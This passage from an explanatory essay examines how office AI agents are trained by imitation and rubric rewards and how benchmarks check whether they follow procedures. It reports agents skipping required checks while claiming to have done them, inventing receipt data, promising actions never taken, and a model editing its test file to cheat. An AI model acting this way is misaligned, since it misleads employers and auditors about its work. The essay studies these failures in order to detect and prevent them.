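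Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Under the simple model, the grader has about a 75% chance of reaching the right verdict, and an expert has an 82% chance. The 66% average also overstates the grader's ability, because agreement was highest on weak models, whose products are easy to tell from an expert's. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human would have agreed with the experts on most of them, but it could never have identified a model that outperformed people.

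The grader agreed less with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own output. Hong also reports that models in Epoch's test preferred their own work to better work by people. An employer could reduce this risk by using a grader from another developer and having a clerk regrade a sample of runs, including some that passed.

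Consistent errors in grades do more harm in training than random ones, as they do in labels inferred from video. If a grader always gives higher scores to confident prose, the trained model will learn to write it.

### Using a rubric as a reward

A rubric can replace the reward model in reinforcement learning. The assistant attempts a task several times, and a grader, usually another model, decides whether each attempt meets each criterion. The reward for an attempt is the weighted share of criteria it met:

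R = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k,

where c_k is 1 if the attempt met criterion k and 0 if it did not, and w_k is the criterion's weight. In a common form of training, each attempt then shifts the model's parameters in the direction

(R − R̄) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where R̄ is the average reward of the attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would most quickly raise the quantity after it.

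Cloning uses the same sum, except that the actions are a person's instead of the model's, and the weight is always 1 instead of depending on the grade. Training on grades makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. The weight applies to every action in an attempt, so if a high-scoring attempt skips a check, skipping it becomes more likely too. Imitation still has a large influence on the result, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. If the clone never opens a purchase order, none of its attempts contain the check, so training can't reinforce it even if the rubric rewards it.

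A rubric is easier to inspect and correct than a reward model trained on preferences. An employer who disagrees with a criterion can rewrite it, whereas changing a preference model means collecting new comparisons. Rubrics also work for reports and advice, for which nobody can write a reliable automatic test.

But criteria that describe only the finished product can make skipping a check the better strategy. Suppose opening the purchase order sometimes makes the assistant run out of time, so it finishes 95% of runs with the check and 99% without it. Every finished payment record includes the words "matched to purchase order" and gets full marks, unless the money went to a forger, in which case the score is zero. Assume that the check catches every forgery, and that stopping one also earns full marks. If f is the share of forged invoices, the expected rewards are

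0.95 with the check, and 0.99 × (1 − f) without it.

Skipping the check earns a higher average grade when fewer than about 4% of invoices are forged. In most departments the share is probably far lower, so training would teach the assistant to skip the check but still report having done it.

An employer could prevent this by adding forged invoices to the training tasks. If 10% were forged, skipping the check would earn only 0.89, and the assistant would learn to check because checking affects the result. This works only if the assistant cannot recognise the planted invoices by some other sign, such as an unusual invoice number. Otherwise it could learn to check only those and skip the rest.

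Another solution is to add a criterion for the step itself and grade it from the log of the run. If opening the order were worth 10% of the marks, skipping it would again earn at most 0.89. But a criterion worded to require the clerk's menu click would penalise an assistant that found the order by search, just as a comparison with recorded actions does. An assistant could also meet a criterion for opening the order without comparing anything before closing it again.

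Several published results suggest that a grade can rise without the work improving in every respect. In Artificial Analysis's tests on simulated projects that last several weeks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the rubric and on the quality of its analysis, but lower on presentation. OpenAI adjusts its scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, for the length of the answer, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok often promised files but failed to deliver them, so a grader who read only the accompanying message would have thought the work was complete.

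These examples don't show that training on rubrics caused the problem, since the developers have not published the rewards they used. WebGPT offers more direct evidence about reward models. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons, to estimate people's preferences without paying for each judgement. It predicted those preferences well as long as they had not used reinforcement learning to raise scores from the first reward model. A department that trains its assistant on a rubric therefore can't rely on another model's grades to confirm the improvement, and needs people to check some of the runs, including the steps that led to each payment.

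## Whether agents work by the procedures people use and intend

People need a way to compare one run with another to check the steps that led to a payment. Logs of single actions are hard to compare, because a clerk may click and type hundreds of times to do what an agent does with one short program. Some researchers have therefore begun to group actions into named steps and compare those. Others test whether agents follow a written procedure.

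### Similar steps, different tools

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks, such as matching invoices, in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and let them use any software they liked, which produced 48 recordings. Four agents also attempted every task, which produced another 64. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

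A cleaned human recording averaged 981 actions and an agent's averaged 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action. To make them comparable, software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, such as when a worker switched from a browser to a spreadsheet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose into steps, named the goal of each step, and grouped the steps into larger ones until they formed a tree. Finally, the model paired the steps of two workflows, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.

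The main score is the share of all steps in the two workflows that match a step in the other. A second score is the share of matched steps that come in the same order. Suppose a clerk takes ten steps to pay an invoice, and an agent does the same but skips the purchase order check. Then 18 of the combined 19 steps match, so the agent scores 95% on the first measure and 100% on the second, despite the missing check.

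Averaged across the five skills, human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the shared steps were in the same order. The paper also reports a lower figure, 74.6%, for all pairs of a person and an agent. Agents that got to the end of the task resembled people who worked without AI about as closely as those people resembled one another. These agents shared 84.4% of their steps with those people, who shared 84.0% with one another.

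Agents resembled people less one level down the tree, where a step such as "analyse the data" splits into smaller ones. Agents matched 34.9% of these smaller steps when the person also wrote programs, but only 7.1% when the person did not. One agent, OpenHands with GPT-4o, raised the first figure considerably by matching 60.0%, while the other three averaged 26.5%. Agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, even to design a logo or a web page, which people mostly did on screen.

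Matching steps did not mean matching results. The researchers scored each run by the checkpoints it passed:

| Skill | Steps matched | People's score | Agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents scored lowest in engineering, where their steps most closely matched people's. The matching figures may leave out agents that got stuck, whereas the scores include them, so the table doesn't show that working more like people makes agents perform worse. But a department that knew only that an agent shared 88% of its clerks' steps would know little about whether the agent's calculations were correct.

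None of these agents was cloned from the freelancers, so the study can't show what cloning adds. It measures how closely the agents' procedures resemble the freelancers', and any resemblance could come from the instructions, from general training, or from there being only one sensible order for the work. The agents also date from 2025, and three people per task are too few to show how much procedures vary.

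About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for a single step shared 76.8% of their steps with people who worked without it, but those who handed over the whole task shared only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging. An employer who records staff today may therefore record people supervising an AI, and an agent trained on those recordings would learn to supervise.

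### When the label repeats the instruction

In one task, agents had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered the file, and its written reasoning did not mention this. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other copies.

Comparing steps can miss such behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the label for a step often just restated the user's instruction. One label was "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", although the agent had invented five entries. A person who really extracted the data would have a step with a similar name, so the two could count as a match.

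The quality check on the labels is unlikely to catch this. The same model that wrote the labels judges whether the actions attempt to make progress towards the named goal. It rated 95.6% of the agents' steps as consistent with their goals. Wang and colleagues suggest looking directly for differences between the instruction and what the agent did.

They also tried giving an agent a person's workflow as an example. On the bills task, the agent then viewed the bills one at a time, as the person had, and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. On a data analysis task where an agent could not navigate the folders, the example did not help. These are single cases, but they suggest that a recorded procedure helps an agent that lacks a method much more than one that can't carry out a step it already knows about.

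### A newer comparison with fixed labels

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) withhold the task description from their labelling model so that its labels don't repeat the instruction. The model receives the actions and the names of windows and buttons, and must choose each method from a fixed list of 14, which includes "open", "edit" and "verify".

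They compared recordings of 30 tasks by eight sighted people, eight blind people who used a screen reader, and two agents, one of which also had to work through a screen reader. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how similar the recurring patterns of one to three consecutive labels are:

| Comparison | Single operations | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent and sighted people | 42.8 | 73.5 |
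| Sighted people with one another | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| Screen-reader agent and blind people | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Blind people with one another | 93.8 | 71.4 |

At the level of methods, each agent resembled the people almost as closely as the people resembled one another, which supports the earlier study. The screen-reader agent also scored high for similarity on single operations, but this is weak evidence because almost everything the agent and the blind users did was a key press or a shortcut. The agent used 102 different keys and shortcuts, and the blind users used 225.

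Short lists of labels make high scores easier to reach because different actions can get the same label. Opening a purchase order and opening an email are both "open" unless the comparison also uses a separate label for the object. When researchers labelled 30 recordings by hand, the model's labels for the method matched theirs for 79.5% of actions. Most of the disagreements were about where one step ended and the next began.

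The agents corrected themselves less often than people did, and often skipped extra steps such as seeking help or closing spare windows. The ordinary agent pursued 45 different goals over the 30 tasks, while the sighted people pursued 86, though eight people would likely show more variety than one agent. However, the ordinary agent verified its work more often than the sighted people did.

### Comparing clones with their own demonstrators

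To learn how cloning affects a procedure, researchers would have to compare a clone with the people it learned from. Such comparisons exist for robots. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) measures how much a clone differs from the demonstrations in the situations it reaches and the time it takes. On a task called Aligning, an ordinary clone succeeded 66% of the time. A version that produces "inner speech" to guide its behaviour was closer to the demonstrations in both the situations it reached and the time it took.

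*MIMESIS* (2026) trains models to play the human user in conversations. In a test built on 600 real conversations, its larger model matched the real person's behaviour 94.0% of the time, averaged over five qualities such as style and pacing. Claude Opus 5, the best general model in the comparison, scored 80.6%. A small model trained to imitate users can therefore resemble people more closely than a much stronger general model.

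Neither result concerns a work procedure. An accounts department could run the missing experiment by training a clone on some of its clerks' recordings, then giving the clone and the clerks the same new batch of invoices. The agreement between two clerks would show how closely a good clone should be expected to agree with them.

### Benchmarks of written procedures

A written procedure, which organisations call a standard operating procedure (SOP), is a firmer standard than the habits of a few people, but it can leave out a good deal. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a real SOP for registering patients at a Texas health centre. It tells staff to verify insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it appears twice. Experienced staff presumably know both. A recording of their work would show how they verify insurance, but it might not show why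 they do it again.

Nandi and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, built their benchmark around procedures of this sort. For the current version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote the procedures, a model generated simulated tools and data, and the experts checked those tools and data. The benchmark has 2,411 tasks under 13 procedures, including patient intake, classifying dangerous goods and verifying business customers. The agent receives the procedure, the case details and a set of tools, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one.

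In the first version, two agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48%. In the current version, Claude 4 Opus has the best average, 72.4%, but both the tasks and the models have changed. The best result on each procedure ranges from 58% for verifying businesses to 100% for patient intake. On one procedure, removing 20 tools that the task did not need raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 20.8% to 37%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but not necessarily. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged only 63.3% with the same agent design that Claude 4 Opus used to reach 72.4%.

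Two related benchmarks are WONDERBREAD (2024), which tests models on managing business processes, and *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on complicated business procedures. Nandi and colleagues note that *SOP-Maze* lacks the tools an agent would need to carry out those procedures.

Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) gives results for newer models on a benchmark developed by ServiceNow, a business software company. Agents carry out 1,117 tasks in working copies of business systems and must follow company policy. A task counts as completed only if it passes all of its checks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 51% of tasks completed, and it passed 79% of the individual checks. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), where work is more structured and policy matters more, and highest in email (58%). Claude Fable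 5 is still first on Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, which now includes GPT-6.2 Astra, with 51.1%.

These checks examine the final state of the databases, so they can catch a broken rule that leaves a trace there. In a sample task about preparing for an external audit, the agent has to mark two incidents as resolved but not closed, and it scores zero if it closes them. But reading a document doesn't change a database, so an agent that never opened the purchase order could still pass.

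### Correct answers without the procedure

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four open-weight models on SOP-Bench and logged every tool call. They counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools the case required. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 4.5% of runs gave a correct answer without meeting even this low standard.

The problem was much worse in the procedure for verifying businesses, where the models bypassed the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of their correct answers. Kimi K2.5, the strongest model tested, did so in 48% of its correct answers, so stronger models evidently have this problem too.

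Clearer instructions made bypassing more common. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to include explicit words such as MUST, along with exact tool names and precise thresholds. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of correct answers it reached by bypassing the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. The precise rules apparently let the model work out the likely answer without consulting the tools. An employer who tested only the answers would see the improvement but miss the increase in bypassing.

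Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for a wider range of violations on τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop and another model plays the customer. GPT-5 judged each run on six points: whether the agent obeyed company policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The results for the shop were:

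| Model | Success by the benchmark's own test | Success with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Kimi ranks ahead of Mistral when violations are counted. Across both settings, 27% to 78% of successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

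These figures include errors other than skipped steps. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined by hand, actions that broke policy made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model. Many of the rest were false statements to customers. The manual review confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 cases GPT-5 had flagged, but it did not cover runs that GPT-5 had passed, so GPT-5 may have missed violations, including its own.

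The review also found that some agents were wrongly marked as failing. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer, so an agent that used one of them failed when its database was compared with the expected one. A benchmark needs a list of acceptable options, whether it tests whole procedures or single actions such as clicks.

Neither Nandi and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report how employees would score on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether agents break the rules more often than staff do. Suchman's study of an accounting office shows that competent people depart from written steps, but a single case can't show how often people do so. An employer who expects perfect compliance from an agent may be holding it to a higher standard than anyone in the department.

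### Enforcing steps and training on them

An employer can enforce a procedure without training the agent by revealing it one step at a time. In Schabert and Peters' version, a server gives the agent one instruction and releases the next only after the agent reports what it did. Correct answers that bypassed the procedure fell to 0.2–0.3% of runs, and runs that followed the procedure rose from 76–95% to 95–99%.

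The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained the most. The share of its runs that were both correct and followed the procedure rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and running the agents cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. In video classification, an early choice depends on what comes later, which an agent that has only the current step can't see. The share of correct, procedure-following runs on that task fell by 21.6 points on average.

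The gain in compliance also depends on requiring only half the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, compliance fell under step-by-step delivery for two of the four models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. They doubt that either standard is quite right, because SOP-Bench does not list which tools each case needs. A list drawn from successful runs under one method made the other method look worse.

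Training can reward steps as well as results. Suppose an assistant processes a genuine invoice eight times, opens the purchase order in four of the attempts, and pays correctly in all eight. If training rewards only the result, every attempt earns the average reward of 1, so every action has a weight of zero and training does nothing to encourage opening the purchase order.

Now suppose that a grader also gives 0.5 for opening the order before paying. Let r_t be the grade for step t and R the reward for the result. The weight of an action at step t becomes

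(r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T + R) − b_t,

where b_t is the average of the same sum over all runs at that stage. Up to and including the check, the sum is 1.5 in the four careful runs and 1 in the others, and the average is 1.25. The actions in the careful runs therefore get a weight of +0.25, and those in the careless runs −0.25. After the check, every sum is 1 and every weight is zero. The assistant learns to open the order although doing so changed none of the results. A rubric for the whole run would favour the careful runs too, but it would also reinforce whatever the assistant happened to do after the check.

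There is little evidence that training on steps makes agents follow office procedures. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding agents just for producing an output encourages them to invent data, and suggest intermediate checkpoints, but they did not test this. Schabert and Peters mention an earlier project, *Watch Every Step!* (2024), that trained agents on step-by-step signals. Their own experiment changed how agents received the procedure, not how they were trained, so its gains don't show what training on steps would achieve.

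Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to label one recording by hand, without judging whether the steps were right. At that rate, 200 runs would take 83 hours, and reinforcement learning usually needs far more runs, so a model would have to do most of the grading. Its mistakes would add up over a long run. If it wrongly marked down 2% of good steps, a flawless run of 20 steps would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong mark. The error would be small if the step grades were averaged, but a rule that rejected any run with a violation would throw out a third of the flawless 20-step runs.

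### When another procedure will do

How closely an agent should follow people's steps depends on what the steps are for. An employer who needs a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows cleaned wants the same clean rows whether a clerk does it by hand or an agent does it with a program. Wang and colleagues expect the program to be faster and to make fewer mistakes. The low agreement they found on smaller steps is therefore not a fault in itself, and an agent trained to reproduce the clerk's clicks might well do the job worse.

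A useful test is whether the employer would still accept the result after learning that the agent had skipped a step. By this test, an accounts department could let the agent look up the purchase order in its own way, but not omit the check.

In audits and approvals, the procedure is a large part of what the organisation wants. A bank that verifies a business customer must be able to show that it did so. If an agent guesses the right verdict, as Kimi K2.5 did in nearly half of its correct answers, the bank has no evidence to give an auditor. The auditor needs a log of tool calls, recorded by software that the agent can't edit, because the agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In the airline runs, 18.9% of GPT-5's errors were mismatches between what it told the customer and what it did, often because it promised an action and never carried it out.

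Whether an approval is valid also depends on who gives it. Suppose a second person has to approve every payment above £10,000. An assistant that prepares such a payment and then approves it has completed every named step in the right order, and would score 100% for matching steps. But no second person has looked at the payment, which is the purpose of the rule. Neither of the studies that compare people with agents records who performed each step, because each recording comes from a single worker. A department that wanted to test compliance with approvals would have to add this information to the log.

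Sometimes the procedure itself is wrong. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse inspection procedure from their main results because a bug in its barcode tool made faithful agents give the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents that saw the whole procedure at once scored better by avoiding the tool. A warehouse would prefer their answers, but if they avoided the tool without telling anyone, it would stay broken for everyone else. The bug was visible in the logs of agents that followed each step. In similar logs from a customer service procedure, agents decided to escalate a complaint before considering whether it was already resolved. Another model reordered the instructions in under a minute. In pilot runs, this reduced the accuracy lost to step-by-step delivery from 14 percentage points to 4.

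## What to copy when an exact copy is impossible

Sometimes an assistant can't do what the demonstrator did because it lacks the speed, the senses or the skill. Training then favours the closest behaviour available, and which behaviour is closest depends on how the trainer measures the difference. An agent that cleans a spreadsheet with a program is a different case, because it could have edited the cells one by one, as a clerk would.

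Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, used a small example in his Arbital post *Against mimicry* to argue that the behaviour closest to the user's can be worthless. The post is about a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it.

### A robot that imitates best by failing

A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the collapse almost exactly.

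Let q be the share of trials in which the robot stacks the blocks slowly, so it fails in the remaining 1 − q. The reverse KL, which penalises a learner for doing what the demonstrator wouldn't, is

KL(robot ‖ human) = q ln(q / 0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.05).

If the robot always fails, the first term is zero and the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that.

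Cloning minimises the forward KL, which here contains the term 0.95 ln(0.95/0), so it is infinite for every policy the robot could follow and can't rank them. Real models usually give every action at least a little probability, which keeps the loss finite. Suppose a model gives 0.1% to the fast stack, which the robot can't do. If it gives the rest to failing, the average loss is 6.56 nats. If it instead gives 5% to failing and the rest to stacking slowly, the loss is 6.71. Slow stacking never appears in the recordings, so giving it probability does nothing to lower the loss.

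| Measure of the match | Robot always fails | Robot stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL(robot ‖ human) | 3.0 nats | Infinite |
| Average cloning loss, with 0.1% on the fast stack | 6.56 nats | 6.71 nats |
| Log loss of the best judge telling them apart | 0.10 nats | 0.03 nats |

The judge in the last row sees one trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and estimates the probability that it was the person's. A higher loss means the robot is harder to detect, so the robot that always fails does better on this measure too. If the judge is scored only on guessing correctly whose trial it was, the two robots tie, because the best judge is right 97.5% of the time against either. Christiano's claim that failing makes the robot hardest to detect therefore depends on how the judge is scored.

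The example still works if the person stacks slowly once in a million trials. All the values are then finite, but the robot's best match copies the person's ratio of slow stacks to failures, 0.000001 to 0.05, so the robot stacks the blocks about once in 50,000 trials.

One option is to have the person operate the robot by remote control, so that the recordings contain only movements the robot can make. This avoids the physical mismatch, but the model may still be too small to reproduce the behaviour or have too few recordings to learn it from.

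### Choosing what to compare

Now suppose the trainer describes each trial only as "stacked" or "not stacked". The person stacks the blocks 95% of the time and the robot does so with probability q, so both KL divergences are zero when q = 0.95. This change in what the trainer compares is enough to make the best imitation a robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials.

This match is still too literal. A robot that always stacked the blocks would have a reverse KL of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, so a robot that deliberately failed one trial in twenty would score better.

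A description can also leave out too much. Suppose a clerk reads the handwritten delivery note for each invoice and marks 95% of invoices "goods received". If the trainer compares only how often invoices get the mark, an assistant that can't read handwriting can match the clerk perfectly by marking 95% of them at random. An assistant that emails the warehouse to ask what arrived can't score any higher. To distinguish the two assistants, the description has to include whether there was evidence that the goods had arrived.

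What counts as a good imitation therefore depends on what is compared. Comparing clicks measures action fidelity, comparing steps and checks measures procedural fidelity, and comparing results can measure goal fidelity if the description covers the results that matter.

A trainer can instead keep the time in the comparison and state how much each difference matters. Suppose a slow stack is 1 unit away from a fast one, and a collapse is 10 units from either. The earth mover's distance is the smallest total, counting probability moved times distance moved, needed to turn one distribution into the other. It is 9.5 for the robot that always fails, 1.45 for one that always stacks slowly, and 0.95 for one that stacks slowly 95% of the time. This ranking is much more sensible, though it still rewards copying the person's failures. Someone also has to set the distances, which is harder for two written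 answers than for two piles of blocks.

*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, AI Alignment Forum, 2016) proposed matching only a few chosen features of the behaviour. For example, if a person's answers are numbers, a model could match only their average and spread. Even infants adapt what they copy to the circumstances, but *Rational imitation for robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) described deciding what to copy as an unsolved problem in robotics.

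### Scoring success as well as resemblance

Christiano's first remedy is to have a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and train the robot to maximise that score. If the rater gives 0.9 for a slow stack and 0 for a collapse, training favours the slow stack. But maximising a score can exploit mistakes in it, as with any reward model. Christiano considered maximisation a sensible response, and the only well understood one, but still wanted a form of imitation without its problems.

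Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined an automatic test of success with a measure of resemblance to people. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell human work from the first model's work. The reward for each attempt is

c × D,

where c is 1 if the attempt passes the test and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person produced it.

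Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to fix bugs in programs from coding competitions, using 22,000 examples of fixes by people. Cloning taught it to make small edits like theirs, but barely raised its accuracy. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone raised accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. When the reward combined the tests with the discriminator's score, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as people's. The model therefore learned to keep its edits small from the demonstrations and to make them correct from the tests. Training on the discriminator's score without the tests didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that this is because a demonstration clearly shows that an edit is small, but only implies that it is correct.

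This reward wouldn't fix the stacking robot's behaviour by itself. If the discriminator is given the time each stack took, it can identify every slow stack as the robot's, so D is 0. A collapse fails the test, so c is 0, and the robot earns no reward whatever it does. If the discriminator is given only successful stacks, without their times, it can't distinguish the robot's from the person's. D is then ½ for every stack, the average reward is q/2, and the robot does best by stacking the blocks every time. It stops copying the failures only because the trainer chose to withhold the times.

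Damani and colleagues faced a similar choice when they trained a model to write stories. A discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. When they gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead, training was more stable and the grader scored the stories higher.

They also compared two ways of keeping a model close to demonstrations during reinforcement learning. The common method penalises the model, token by token, for moving away from its clone. The other uses a discriminator that reads the whole answer. They tested both on an arithmetic task in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The model cheated more than 96% of the time with no token penalty, and also with a weak or a stronger one. With the discriminator it cheated 1% of the time, and the share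 of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. A cheating answer can reuse most of the clone's tokens, which keeps the token penalty small, but the discriminator can detect the altered test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too, so the trained model cheated less than an exact copy would have.

### Demonstrations the model can copy

The person can also change how they do the task. If they stacked the blocks slowly as often as they failed, the robot would match them best by stacking the blocks half the time. If they stopped trying to stack fast and still failed 5% of the time, the robot would match them best by stacking the blocks 95% of the time.

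One way to arrange this is to record a person working with an AI. The person decides where each block should go, and the AI controls the robot's arm at a speed the robot can manage. Another model then learns from the recordings. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that people with AI assistance may do things no person could do alone, so a model that imitates them isn't limited to human ability. But as the assistance improves, the next model has more to copy, and it may again fall short.

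Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns the person's adjustment into a game in which an AI judge guesses whether the person or the robot did the task. Each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task, so a failure identifies the robot. If the judge learns that fast stacks come from the person, the person slows down to 10 seconds, and the robot's slow stacks become hard to tell from the person's.

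Christiano's second example is a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. A judge may decide that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this judge keeps trying to collect stars and may score few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in another way. To avoid this, the person stops collecting stars.

The AI can learn from the game only what it and the person can both do in the same way. If the person can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling, the AI can't learn to move from the game, even though both can move. The person also needs to understand how the judge identifies them, which is easy when the judge uses a rule about stars but much harder when the judge is a large neural network.

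An office could do this without a judge. Clerks could email the warehouse about each delivery while the recorder runs, instead of reading the handwritten notes, and the assistant would learn a check it can carry out. *RAIL* trains its artificial teacher on the same principle. The drawbacks are that clerks work more slowly while being recorded, and someone has to know in advance what the assistant can't do.

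### Inferring the goal

The third remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrations and trains the model to maximise it. If the inferred reward is 1 for a stack and 0 for a collapse, the robot stacks the blocks slowly every time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a reward function can transfer to an agent whose abilities differ somewhat from the demonstrator's. A policy transfers less easily because it consists of the demonstrator's own actions.

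However, many rewards fit the same behaviour, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats as a central problem of the method. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person does. Martin points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by five doesn't change which actions are best. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell suggest the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

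Rescaling a reward is harmless, but other ambiguities can change what the robot does. If a person always stacks blocks within five seconds, their behaviour fits both "one point for any stack" and "one point for a stack within five seconds". A robot that needs longer than five seconds will stack the blocks if it pursues the first reward, but has no reason to if it pursues the second. A trainer could separate the two by giving the person heavier blocks that take ten seconds to stack. If the person still stacks them, speed is not essential.

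More observation may not help when people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. Only the behaviour, π = p(R), can be observed, and different pairs can produce it. Two explanations of a clerk who checks an unfamiliar supplier are:

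- The clerk wants to avoid wrong payments and picks the best action for that.
- The clerk wants wrong payments and picks the worst action for that.

Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the explanations (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict every action equally well. An assistant that accepted the second explanation and competently pursued −R would try to make wrong payments.

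The second explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for short descriptions can't rule it out, because it differs from the first by only two minus signs. Other explanations may be even shorter, such as that the clerk wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always succeeds. An assistant that adopted this goal would copy everything the clerk does, including the mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like these are among the shortest if the language they are written in can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify when and how badly people err. Their learner is already given what the person would do in every situation, so recording more invoices can't solve the problem.

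They call this "no reason for despair". People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Building a few of these assumptions into the learner might let it infer the rest from data. A common one is that people choose actions with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. The odds of stacking over collapsing are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so under this assumption stacking must be worth ln 19, or 2.94 points, more than a collapse. The robot therefore treats the collapses as noise and learns to stack.

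This assumption works for occasional slips but not for consistent mistakes. If a clerk never checks credit notes because they wrongly believe no check is needed, the learner would treat that belief as a preference.

An employer also has evidence besides behaviour. The head of accounts can explain what the check is for, which rules out the possibility that the clerk wants wrong payments, and can decide whether credit notes need the check. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about learning from actions alone, so it doesn't apply to an employer who also uses these answers, although the employer has to assume the answers can be trusted.

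Ambiguity about the reward also does not matter much while a model stays close to the demonstrations, because all the candidate rewards fit the behaviour there. An influential early method by Abbeel and Ng uses the learned reward to make the learner match measured features of an expert's behaviour, so the reward need not be the one people care about. Christiano notes that this method never outperforms the expert and copies every quirk that the features capture. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the learner has to depart from the demonstrations, as the slow robot must.

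### Learned rewards for language models

A language model's output usually comes without a reward, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, so trainers have to learn one from data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. One adjusts a reward to separate the demonstrations from the model's own outputs, and the other trains the model to bring its outputs closer to them. The hope is that the model can then depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve their purpose.

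*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each token. Fitting the demonstrator's actions is therefore nearly the same as finding a reward that explains them. Such a reward presumably explains the demonstrator's mistakes just as well as their successes, so it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

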